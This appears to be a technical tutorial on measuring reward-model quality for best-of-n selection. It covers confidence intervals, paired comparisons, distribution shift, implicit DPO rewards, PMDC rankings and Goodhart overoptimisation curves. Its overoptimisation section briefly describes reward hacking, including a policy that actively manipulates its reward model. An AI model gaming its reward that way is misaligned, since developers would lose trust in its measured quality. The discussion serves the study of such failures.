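The formula relies on the average being approximately normal. If every value lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval that doesn't need this assumption:

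$$\bar h \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2Q}}.$$

For 500 prompts, Hoeffding's interval is about ±0.061. It is wider than the normal interval because it holds for any distribution between 0 and 1 and any number of prompts, and doesn't use the measured standard deviation. With 500 prompts, the normal interval is usually good enough. Hoeffding's is useful for small tests or when someone needs a guarantee.

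Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend against normal intervals for fewer than a few hundred data points. In their simulations with 100 right-or-wrong results, 95% normal intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For measures that mark each prompt right or wrong, such as top-1 accuracy without ties, they recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. If a reward model picks the best response for all of 20 prompts, the normal interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

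Some measures aren't simple averages over prompts. The share of the possible gain, for example, is a ratio of two averages. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 select from four responses to each of 5,000 prompts and used a bootstrap to calculate an interval for this share. Landesberg drew 5,000 prompts at random with replacement, keeping each prompt's four responses together, recalculated the share, and repeated this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. GPT-5 achieved 21.0% of the possible gain, with an interval from 18.9% to 23.3%. However, Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were also too narrow when there were few data points.

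### Pairs are not independent

Eight responses to each of 500 prompts make 14,000 pairs. If the reward model orders 70% of them correctly and the tester treats every pair as a separate observation, the 95% confidence interval is ±0.8 percentage points. But if accuracy varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, the correct interval is ±1.8 points. The 14,000 pairs then contain as much information as about 2,600 independent ones.

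Errors on pairs from the same prompt are correlated, partly because each response appears in seven pairs. If the reward model ranks the worst response first, that one mistake makes seven pairs wrong. Errors also cluster because some prompts are harder than others. If the pairs were independent, the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts would be about 9 points. A much larger value shows that a confidence interval based on the number of pairs would be too narrow.

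Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found the same effect in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error. For the same reason, the tester should first average PPE rows that share a question, or resample them together.

Extra sampling or scoring on each prompt reduces noise only up to a point. In Miller's example, a test has right-or-wrong answers and questions that range evenly from impossible to trivial. Sampling a second answer to each question cuts the variance of the average score by a third, but even an unlimited number of answers would cut it by only two-thirds. Doubling the number of questions halves the variance, and adding more questions can keep reducing it toward zero. A tester who has already generated and scored a reasonable number of responses per prompt will usually gain more from adding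 prompts than from scoring the same responses again.

### Comparing reward models prompt by prompt

Suppose reward models A and B are tested on the same 500 prompts at $n=8$, and their average reference scores are 0.62 ± 0.039 and 0.66 ± 0.039. The intervals overlap, and treating the two results as independent gives a difference of 0.04 ± 0.056. By that calculation, either model could be better.

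But the results aren't independent. Both reward models do badly on prompts where every response is poor, and on many prompts they select the same response. The tester should subtract A's result from B's on each prompt and calculate the interval from the 500 differences. If both results have the same standard deviation $d$ and a correlation of $r$ across prompts, the standard deviation of the differences is

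$$d\sqrt{2(1-r)}.$$

With $d=0.45$ and $r=0.8$, the difference is 0.04 ± 0.025, which is clear evidence for B. Getting an interval this narrow from separate sets of prompts would take 2,500 prompts for each reward model. Miller recommends publishing the paired differences and their standard errors, because readers can't work them out from two separate intervals.

A paired interval compares two particular reward models, not the methods used to train them. Accuracy also varies with the random seed, as it did among Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models, so a developer who claims that one training method is better has to train with several seeds for each method.

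Noise also tends to inflate the score of a reward model chosen as the best of many. If 16 equally good models had the same standard deviation and correlation as A and B, the one with the highest average on 500 prompts would score about 0.016 above its true average. The error can be much larger if the developer keeps making changes and checking them on the same small set. Hu and Tang had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored higher. The final version's score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on held-out items when 16 test items were used, and 1 to 5 points above it with 256.

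Retesting the chosen model on the prompts reserved for the final test avoids this error, but the set shouldn't be too small. Hu and Tang used 64 unseen items to measure how much the instructions had improved. Their estimates were right on average, but individual ones were off by about 6 points.

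## Testing on prompts and responses unlike the training data

Confidence intervals don't account for how accuracy might change on a different kind of prompt or on responses from another policy. Both come up in practice, since users ask about subjects missing from the training data, and a developer may keep a reward model after replacing the policy. If accuracy falls when both change at once, the tester can't tell which one caused the drop.

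### Four pools

Suppose a developer trained a reward model on chat requests and one policy's responses to them. The tester collects 500 held-out chat requests (the familiar prompts) and 500 legal questions (the new prompts). The policy that wrote the training responses (the familiar policy) and a policy that contributed nothing to the training data each answer all 1,000 prompts eight times. The same reference scores every response. The accuracies below are invented.

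| | Responses from the familiar policy | Responses from the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar prompts | 78% | 70% |
| New prompts | 74% | 60% |

The top left figure is ordinary validation accuracy. Changing only the prompts costs 4 points, and changing only the policy costs 8. If the two losses simply added up, accuracy with both changes would be 66%. It is 60%, so the combination costs another 6 points. Write $a_{00}$ for the accuracy with nothing changed, $a_{10}$ with new prompts, $a_{01}$ with the new policy, and $a_{11}$ with both. Then

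$$\text{extra loss}=a_{10}+a_{01}-a_{00}-a_{11}=74+70-78-60=6.$$

A tester who changed one thing at a time would have missed those 6 points. Neither legal questions nor the new policy causes most of the loss by itself, which suggests collecting comparisons of the new policy's answers to legal questions next.

The policy comparison is more precise than the prompt comparison because both policies answer the same prompts. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 20 points across prompts and a correlation of 0.5 between the two policies, the 95% interval is ±1.8 points for the loss from the new policy. It is ±2.5 points for both the loss from new prompts and the extra loss.

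A reference used for all four pools may be more reliable in some than in others. A judge that orders 10% of chat pairs wrongly might order 20% of legal pairs wrongly. If its errors are independent of the reward model's, a reward model with a true accuracy of 80% on both would appear to be 74% accurate on the chat requests and 68% accurate on the legal questions. People therefore need to check a sample from each pool.

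The design also can't change the prompts without changing the text of the responses, because even the familiar policy writes about law when asked a legal question.

### When the new policy's pairs are harder

A stronger policy makes fewer bad mistakes, so its eight responses to a prompt tend to be closer in quality, which makes them harder to order. Accuracy would therefore fall on such a policy even if the reward model scored each response as well as it scores a weaker policy's.

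To check this, the tester can sort pairs by the gap between their two reference scores. The table below breaks down the top row of the four-pool example, with reference scores from 0 to 10.

| Gap in reference score | Familiar policy: share of pairs | Familiar policy: accuracy | New policy: share of pairs | New policy: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 20% | 60% | 40% | 58% |
| 1 to 3 | 40% | 75% | 40% | 73% |
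| Over 3 | 40% | 90% | 20% | 88% |
| All pairs | 100% | 78% | 100% | 70% |

At every gap, the reward model is only 2 points less accurate on the new policy. Weighting the new policy's accuracies by the familiar policy's shares gives

$$0.2\times58+0.4\times73+0.4\times88=76\%.$$

So 6 of the 8 points come from the new policy having more close pairs, and the other 2 come from something about its responses. The tester should apply the same weights to all four pools before calculating the extra loss, which may then shrink or disappear.

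Matching explains the drop, but a developer who plans to use the new policy will still get its close pairs and should expect 70%.

Noise in the reference scores makes the matching imperfect. Suppose true gaps are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $s$, and noise adds an error with standard deviation $e$ to each gap. A measured gap $g$ then corresponds to an average true gap of

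$$g\,\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}.$$

With $e=1$, a measured gap of 2 corresponds to an average true gap of 1.6 for a policy with $s=2$, but only 1.0 for a policy with $s=1$, so the stronger policy's pairs are still harder after matching. Averaging several reference scores for each response reduces the problem.

Matching by gap doesn't work with right-or-wrong labels, because every pair of one right and one wrong response has the same gap. The tester can instead train a second reward model on the new policy's responses and test it on them, as in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* If the second model also does badly, the pairs are probably just hard.

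### An early test with translations

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, filled all four pools by translating text. They tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on human comparisons of English summaries, drawn from a collection that was also in the model's training data. Each prompt was a post to summarise. They machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

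| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the posts lowered accuracy by 2.0 points, and translating the summaries lowered it by 6.6. Translating both lowered it by 7.9, slightly less than the sum. The pattern was the same in each language. With only the summaries translated, accuracy ranged from 65.2% in German to 66.4% in Spanish.

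Translation avoids most of the problem of harder pairs, because every pool contains the same summaries in one language or another. But a clumsy translation can blur or even reverse the difference between two summaries, and then the original human label is wrong. Translating only the post is less risky, because the summaries stay as the labellers saw them. Some of the difference between 2.0 and 6.6 points may therefore come from the translation software.

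Calibration error measures whether the reward model's accuracy matches its confidence, which is the Bradley–Terry probability that the higher-scoring response is better. LeVine and colleagues sorted the $N$ pairs into ten bins by confidence and calculated

$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{N_m}{N}\,\big|\text{average confidence in bin } m-\text{accuracy in bin } m\big|,$$

where $N_m$ is the number of pairs in bin $m$. If the reward model is 88% confident on average in one bin but right on only 70% of its pairs, that bin contributes 18 points times its share of the pairs. Best-of-n doesn't use these probabilities, but they matter to a developer who sends only the uncertain pairs to people. With translated summaries the reward model became less accurate and its confidence didn't fall enough to match, so too few of its mistakes would reach a person.

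To vary the size of the shift, LeVine and colleagues also corrupted the English text by randomly inserting, deleting or replacing words. Accuracy again fell more when they corrupted the summaries than when they corrupted the posts. Calibration got worse with light corruption of the summaries, then improved with heavy corruption until it was better than on the original text. That improvement means little, because a reward model that is 50% confident and 50% accurate is perfectly calibrated but useless. The researchers also doubt that the original labels still apply to heavily corrupted text.

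Accuracy fell less than expected even when random words replaced the posts. The paper interprets this as relative insensitivity to unfamiliar prompts. It could equally mean that the reward model judged the summaries largely on their own, for example by fluency or length, and hardly used the posts. Such a model would pass any test with new prompts as long as those cues still distinguished better summaries from worse ones.

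They also tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the two proxy scores alone, using the quantity $-\log(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$. It separated pairs with translated summaries from the original pairs with an AUC of 0.73, and pairs with translated posts with an AUC of 0.63. The arbitrary offset in each prompt's scores changes this quantity, which may be one reason detection was weak.

### A second policy

LeVine and colleagues tested one reward model on one kind of text, and a later experiment with a real second policy gave evidence for the opposite conclusion. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on responses from the GLM family of language models, then ran best-of-n on responses from GLM4-9B-chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, sampled at a temperature of 0.9. The prompts came from MATH-500 and GSM8K (mathematics), GPQA (science) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

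Hou and colleagues compared outcome reward models, which score the whole response, with process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring of n responses, so a process reward model's step scores must be reduced to one score per response. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists three common choices: the last step's score, the lowest score and the product of all the scores. Hou and colleagues favour the last step's score, citing earlier evidence that it works best for best-of-n.

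Individual steps were labeled automatically. A language model continued the solution many times from each step, and the label was the share of continuations that reached the right answer. Only the mathematics data had these step labels. For programming and general chat, the process reward model learned from one label per response, as the outcome reward model did.

On mathematics, the process reward models generally selected better responses than the outcome reward models, including when the responses came from Llama. On GPQA, the process reward model with 9 billion parameters did badly with both policies, while the one with 32 billion did about as well as the outcome reward models. On LiveCodeBench, with GLM's responses, the smaller process reward model beat its outcome counterpart, but the larger one didn't.

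The smaller process model's scores on GPQA would be low across the whole bottom row of a four-pool table, because the model failed on this type of question regardless of who had answered it. So LeVine and colleagues' finding that responses matter more than prompts isn't a general rule. Translating a post into French leaves the task the same, whereas moving from mathematics to graduate-level science changes what the reward model has to know. No common scale exists for comparing the size of a change in prompts with that of a change in responses.

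Hou and colleagues plot the second-policy results as curves and describe the differences only in words, so the size of each effect is uncertain. Llama and GLM also start from different accuracies, which makes the heights of their curves hard to compare. The share of the possible gain that each achieves would be a better measure. The two policies are also chat models of similar size and may not differ much in style. A policy trained hard on the reward itself drifts in a more troublesome direction and needs a separate test.

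Their training experiments suggest that training a reward model on more questions helps prevent failures on new prompts. The experiments varied the number of mathematics questions, up to 11,000, and the number of solutions to each. For example, a training set of 55,000 solutions could have 5 for every question, or 40 each for an eighth of the questions. When training sets were the same size, more questions consistently gave better best-of-n results than more solutions per question, and the advantage was larger when selecting from 64 responses than from 4.

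### The reward implied by DPO

A policy $\pi$ trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) can itself serve as a reward model. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before training and $\beta$ a positive constant, the implicit reward is

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

It is high for responses that training has made more probable. Researchers call an ordinary reward model explicit by contrast.

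Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward model on the same pairs. They used three language models and three preference collections: UltraFeedback, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They tested each reward model on held-out pairs from its training collection and on five other collections. These are the averages over the nine combinations of language model and training collection.

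| | Same collection | Other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward models | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Implicit reward models | 76.7% | 63.5% |

Validation on the training collection showed no difference. On other collections the implicit reward was worse in all nine combinations, by 1.0 to 4.9 points, though there were exceptions on single collections. For example, with the smallest language model, Gemma 2B, the implicit reward trained on Arena votes was slightly better on UltraFeedback pairs (67.0% versus 66.2%).

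The ten-point fall for explicit reward models may come from unfamiliar data, but the collections also differ in difficulty and in who labelled them. Lin and colleagues' detailed results help separate these causes. The table gives the accuracy of the explicit reward models built on Gemma 2B.

| Trained on | UltraFeedback pairs | Arena pairs | HH-RLHF pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7% | 74.4% | 58.0% |
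| Arena | 66.2% | 74.1% | 54.2% |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9% | 67.4% | 70.4% |

In the top row, the UltraFeedback model scores 3.3 points lower on Arena pairs than on UltraFeedback pairs. The model trained on Arena votes did no better on the Arena pairs, so the unfamiliar data may not have hurt the UltraFeedback model (although UltraFeedback is a much larger collection, which could have made up for any harm). On HH-RLHF pairs, the UltraFeedback model scores 19.7 points lower than on UltraFeedback pairs and 12.4 points lower than the model trained on HH-RLHF. The 12.4-point gap is the better estimate of the effect of unfamiliar data, because comparing models on the same test pairs controls for difficulty. Training a second reward model on the new policy's responses controls for difficulty in the same way.

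Lin and colleagues also tested new prompts and new responses separately. For new prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles that the same labellers had compared. For new responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts and had two versions of Llama 3 8B answer them, with GPT-4 as the judge. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit one in both tests. The two tests used different training data, so they can't show which change hurt performance more.

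The difference also affected training. Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to label new pairs for two more rounds of DPO. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

### New wording or new subject

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that the implicit reward's weakness depends on how the test data differ from the training data. They trained explicit and implicit reward models on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. Explicit reward models were usually more accurate on these rewritten responses. On mathematics and code, which are far from the training data, implicit ones did about as well or better.

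An explicit reward model calculates its score from the language model's internal state, which tends to be similar for two responses that mean the same thing. The implicit reward instead adds up log-probabilities of particular tokens, so training can lower the reward of a paraphrase of the preferred response. For example, if training makes "Yes" more probable as the first word of a response, some other first words, possibly including "Absolutely", must become less probable because the probabilities add up to 1.

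In a small experiment, researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to score agreement higher. Both kinds were right every time on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right in only 2% of cases. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models usually scored the paraphrased disagreement higher.

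Another explanation had been that implicit reward models have a harder task, because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this on the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, where producing a correct route is much harder than checking one. The implicit reward models couldn't produce a single correct route, yet they ordered 99.3% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for explicit reward models.

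The explicit reward models also lost accuracy when responses to general chat prompts had new wording. This agrees with LeVine and colleagues' result, though the reward models were different and the translator was better. Razin and colleagues' work also suggests adding a fifth pool of paraphrases of the familiar policy's responses to familiar prompts. If accuracy drops as much on the paraphrases as on the new policy's responses, wording alone may explain the loss. The tester should check a sample of the paraphrases to make sure the better response is still better.

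### Searching for disagreements

The four pools test changes the tester has thought of. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses disagreements between the reward models to choose what to label. Its method, PMDC, has four steps.

1. **Build a large pool without labels.** Luo and colleagues collected prompts from six benchmarks and rewrote them to make them more varied and complex, partly so that the reward models were less likely to have trained on them. They took 1,000 prompts and had five language models, drawn at random from 20, answer each one. Ten reward models then scored all 5,000 responses.

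2. **Find the largest disagreements.** Each reward model's scores are first rescaled so that its lowest score in the whole pool is 0 and its highest is 1. For reward models A and B with rescaled scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the disagreement over responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt is
$$D=\big|[s_A(y_1)-s_A(y_2)]-[s_B(y_1)-s_B(y_2)]\big|.$$
If A gives the responses 0.9 and 0.3 and B gives them 0.4 and 0.6, then $D=|0.6-(-0.2)|=0.8$. The method keeps the ten pairs with the largest $D$ for every two reward models. Ten reward models make 45 match-ups, so there are 450 pairs to label, compared with 10,000 if someone labelled every pair in the pool.

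3. **Judge them.** Claude Sonnet 4 saw each prompt with its two responses and had to choose one. If it agreed with A and not B, A won the point. A pair on which both reward models were right, or both wrong, didn't count.

4. **Rank the reward models.** A Bradley–Terry model turns the wins into one strength per reward model.

| Reward model | Strength | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 2.49 | 91.6% |
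| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 1.27 | 74.8% |
| Reward-Model-Mistral-7B-instruct-unified | 0.75 | 65.3% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.07 | 49.9% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 0.00 | 48.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −0.19 | 44.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | 37.6% |
| Reward-Model-Deberta-v3-large-v2 | −0.51 | 36.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | −1.01 | 26.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | −1.06 | 24.9% |

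The gap of 1.22 between the top two strengths means the first should win about 77% of the points between them. The ranking changed little across five runs with new prompts and responses. Choosing ten pairs at random for each match-up gave much less stable rankings. On a sample of 200 pairs, the judge agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time. Two other judge models did almost as well, so the choice of judge probably doesn't explain the result.

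Surprisingly, the model in last place is the same Skywork model that Zhao and Jun used as a grader. Its developers report that it agrees with 77.3% of the human votes in PPE. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate how robust it is. Their examples include reward models that preferred short answers where the question called for a detailed one. But the model's last-place result and its 77.3% agreement don't contradict each other, because they measure different things.

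### Why the ranking isn't an accuracy

When two reward models prefer different responses, exactly one of them agrees with the judge, so their agreement rates on such pairs must average 50%, however good or bad the models are. The ten figures in the table average 49.9%, but this average doesn't show how good the reward models are.

Here are two invented cases, each with 10,000 pairs.

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
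|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reward models | 8,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 90% | 85% |
| Poor reward models | 5,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 3,500 | 60% | 55% |

A wins two-thirds of the disagreements in both cases. Labelling only disagreements can't distinguish the cases, because they differ only in pairs where A and B agree. PMDC also misses any mistake that all the reward models share.

The method uses only the most extreme disagreements, which may not resemble the rest. A reward model could lose nine of its ten largest disagreements with another model and still win most of the other 1,490. Also, if a reward model gives one response an extremely high score, rescaling squeezes its other scores together, so its preferences look weak. The largest values of $D$ will then mostly come from pairs on which the other model has a strong preference, and that model may be unusually reliable on those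 pairs.

PMDC is therefore better at finding failures than at choosing a reward model for everyday use. Luo and colleagues also used it to gather training data. Fine-tuning a reward model on 4,500 selected pairs raised its RewardBench 2 score from 56.8% to 59.9%, but lowered its score on the Focus section from 64.2% to 58.8%. They didn't test 4,500 random pairs for comparison, so the selection may have contributed little to the gain. The number of labels needed for a ranking also grows quickly with the number of reward models. Ranking a hundred of them would take 4,950 match-ups and 49,500 labels.

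A tester who wants to know how much more accurate A is than B can still save labels by sampling their disagreements at random. Let $d$ be the share of all pairs on which they disagree, which the tester can count without any labels, and $w$ the share of those disagreements that A wins. Then

$$\text{accuracy of A}-\text{accuracy of B}=d\,(2w-1).$$

In both invented cases $d=0.15$ and $w=2/3$, which gives the correct difference of 5 points. With 450 labelled disagreements, the 95% interval is ±1.3 points if the pairs are independent. Labelling 450 pairs drawn from the whole pool instead would give ±3.5 points, but would also show whether the two reward models' accuracies are closer to 90% or to 60%.

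## Detecting overoptimisation with best-of-n curves

A reward model can also fail on familiar prompts and a familiar policy just because the developer selects from more responses. At small $n$, best-of-n mostly weeds out poor responses. At large $n$, it chooses among responses that all have high proxy scores, some only because the reward model overrates them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. On a best-of-n curve, the reference score levels off or falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

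### A gold reward model in place of people

Measuring this effect with human labels would take a great many, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward model instead. They generated pairs of responses with a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy and always labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons. They then ran best-of-n with each proxy and recorded the gold score of the response it selected. Averaged over many prompts, gold scores first rose and then fell as n increased.

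Results for single prompts are much messier. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using a proxy with 12 million parameters, best-of-10 selected "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected an answer about tornadoes, which had a higher proxy score (0.90) but a lower gold score (−0.34). Best-of-30,000 selected an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55. The gold reward model therefore scored potholes above the correct answer, which shows that its scores are right only by definition.

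Larger proxies and more training data both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than guessing. Using four times as many different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't. Gao and colleagues also tried a 6-billion-parameter policy, which gained less from selection because its responses were better to begin with. Its gold score still peaked at almost the same KL distance.

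### From n to KL distance

KL distance has an exact formula for best-of-n. Let $u$ be a response's percentile by proxy score, from 0 to 1. A random response is equally likely to fall at any percentile. The winner among $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$, because any of the $n$ can win and the other $n-1$ must all score lower. KL distance is the winner's average value of $\ln(nu^{n-1})$, and the average of $\ln u$ for the winner is $-1/n$, so

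$$\text{KL}=\ln n+(n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right)=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The formula assumes that no two responses tie. If the policy often repeats itself, best-of-n moves it less far than this.

Writing $d$ for the square root of KL distance, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score's gain over the initial policy closely follows

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial rate of gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly that rate declines. The researchers chose this formula using results up to $n=1{,}000$, about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-60,000, about 10 nats, and the curve extrapolated well. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and $\beta$ was smaller for larger proxies.

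The curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, where its height is $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. A caption in the paper mistakenly gives the peak's position, $\alpha/(2\beta)$, as the maximum score. With the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the peak is at $d=2$, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats and an $n$ of about 148.

| n | KL distance (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
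| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 32 | 2.5 | 1.58 | 0.96 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

A tester with 32 responses per prompt would see the curve still rising at its end. Even with 1,000 responses per prompt, the curve would fall only 0.05 from its peak, which a test on a few hundred prompts could easily miss.

Fitting the formula to a small pool gives an unreliable estimate of where the peak will be, because the peak's position depends heavily on $\beta$. The fit uses the gain divided by $d$, which is a straight line, $\alpha-\beta d$. If $\alpha=1$, the peak is at $n \approx 43$ when $\beta=0.30$ and at $n \approx 1{,}400$ when $\beta=0.20$. The estimates near the end of the pool, which matter most for $\beta$, are also the noisiest.

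### The share of the gain that is real

Some of the gap between proxy and gold scores comes from noise. Suppose a response's proxy score is $S=X+Z$, where $X$ is its gold score and $Z$ is independent noise. Gao and colleagues call selecting for this noise regressional Goodhart, a term from a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. They prove that if $X$ and $Z$ are both normal, a response with proxy score $c$ has an expected gold score of

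$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid S=c]=\mathbb{E}[X]+s\,(c-\mathbb{E}[S]),\qquad s=\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}.$$

$s$ is the share of the proxy gain that carries over to the gold score. If $s=0.5$ and selection raises the proxy score by 2, the gold score rises by 1.

A tester can estimate $s$ from pairwise accuracy. For two responses to the same prompt, let $U$ be the difference in their gold scores, divided by the standard deviation of such differences. The difference in their proxy scores, scaled in the same way, has a correlation of $\sqrt{s}$ with $U$, so it equals $\sqrt{s}\,U+\sqrt{1-s}\,W$, where $W$ is another standard normal variable, independent of $U$.

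Now plot $U$ and $W$ as a point on a plane. All directions from the origin are equally likely. The reward model orders the pair wrongly when the point lies between the line where the gold difference is zero and the line where the proxy difference is zero. These lines cross at an angle of $\arccos\sqrt{s}$, and the point can fall between them on either side of the origin. The chance of an error is therefore $2\arccos(\sqrt{s})$ out of a full turn of $2\pi$, and

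$$\text{accuracy}=1-\frac{\arccos\sqrt{s}}{\pi}=\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\sqrt{s}}{\pi}.$$

Solving for $s$ gives $s=\sin^2\big(\pi(\text{accuracy}-\tfrac12)\big)$.

| Pairwise accuracy | Share of proxy gain that is real (s) | Share of the possible gain achieved (√s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The last column compares the reward model's gain in gold score with the gain from perfect selection. Best-of-$n$ raises the proxy score by $\kappa_n$ standard deviations of $S$, where $\kappa_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal variables. This raises the gold score by $\sqrt{s}\,\kappa_n$ standard deviations of $X$, while perfect selection would raise it by $\kappa_n$. This column is more useful in practice because a real reward model's scores have an arbitrary scale. If a reward model with 75% accuracy achieves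 much less than 71% of the possible gain, its errors do more damage near the top of the ranking than normally distributed noise would.

Under this model the best-of-n curve can never fall, because $\kappa_n$ rises with $n$ and $\sqrt{s}$ doesn't change. At 75% accuracy the gain is 0.73 standard deviations at $n=4$ and 2.29 at $n=1{,}000$. A real fall therefore has to come from something the model leaves out.

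### Failure outside the training range

Gao and colleagues think the main cause is extremal Goodhart, where a pattern in the training data stops holding for extreme responses. If longer answers were better throughout the training pairs, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and best-of-n will select answers that are far too long. On this reading, $\beta$ mostly measures such failures, and noise accounts for the shortfall in $\alpha$. This is an interpretation of the fitted curve, since the researchers didn't measure the two effects separately.

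They also describe causal Goodhart, where selecting on a feature doesn't produce the quality that usually comes with it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the policy actively manipulates the reward model. The researchers thought their models were too weak to do this, and they warn that the fitted curves might not hold for a policy that could.

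The curve can fall without a change in how proxy and gold scores are related. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that independent noise is enough if very large errors are common. As an invented example, suppose half of all responses are good, with a gold score of 1, and half are bad, with a gold score of 0. The table shows the chance that a response with a given proxy score is good.

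| Proxy score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors | Normal errors, twice as large for bad responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% | 45% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% | 2% |
| 10 | Nearly 100% | 73% | 60% | Nearly 0% |

With normal errors, an error of 10 is far rarer than an error of 9, so a response that scores 10 is almost certainly good. With Student's t errors (here with 3 degrees of freedom), an error of 10 is nearly as common as one of 9, so the highest scores carry little information about quality. With Laplace errors, which fall between these cases, the curve levels off. In the last column, bad responses have noisier scores, so nearly all the highest scores belong to bad responses.

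Gui and colleagues ran simulations up to $n=512$. The curve never fell with independent normal errors, but it fell at every noise level they tried when the errors followed a Student's t distribution with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom. When errors were largest for the worst responses, it fell in four of six settings, and in one of those four the reward model still ordered 83% of pairs correctly.

Gui and colleagues also write the height of the best-of-n curve as

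$$R(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,nu^{n-1}\,du,$$

where $Q(u)$ is the average reference score of responses at proxy percentile $u$. If $Q$ never falls as $u$ rises, $R(n)$ can't fall either. A fault confined to the top 0.1% of responses affects a best-of-32 choice 3% of the time and a best-of-1,000 choice 63% of the time, so a pool of 32 gives almost no warning of it.

### Falling curves on programming problems

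Best-of-n curves can fall even within a pool of 32 responses. When Frick and colleagues plotted these curves for PPE, many reward models overoptimised on MBPP Plus, the programming benchmark. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Their pairwise accuracy on MBPP Plus ranged from 44% to 74%, excluding the baseline that favours long responses. On mathematics it ranged from 63% to 79%.

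Gui and colleagues reanalysed the PPE pools for 13 reward models on all five benchmarks, a total of 65 combinations. For each combination, they compared the accuracy of the four responses with the highest proxy scores to the average accuracy of all 32. The top four were correct less often than average in six combinations, all on MBPP Plus.

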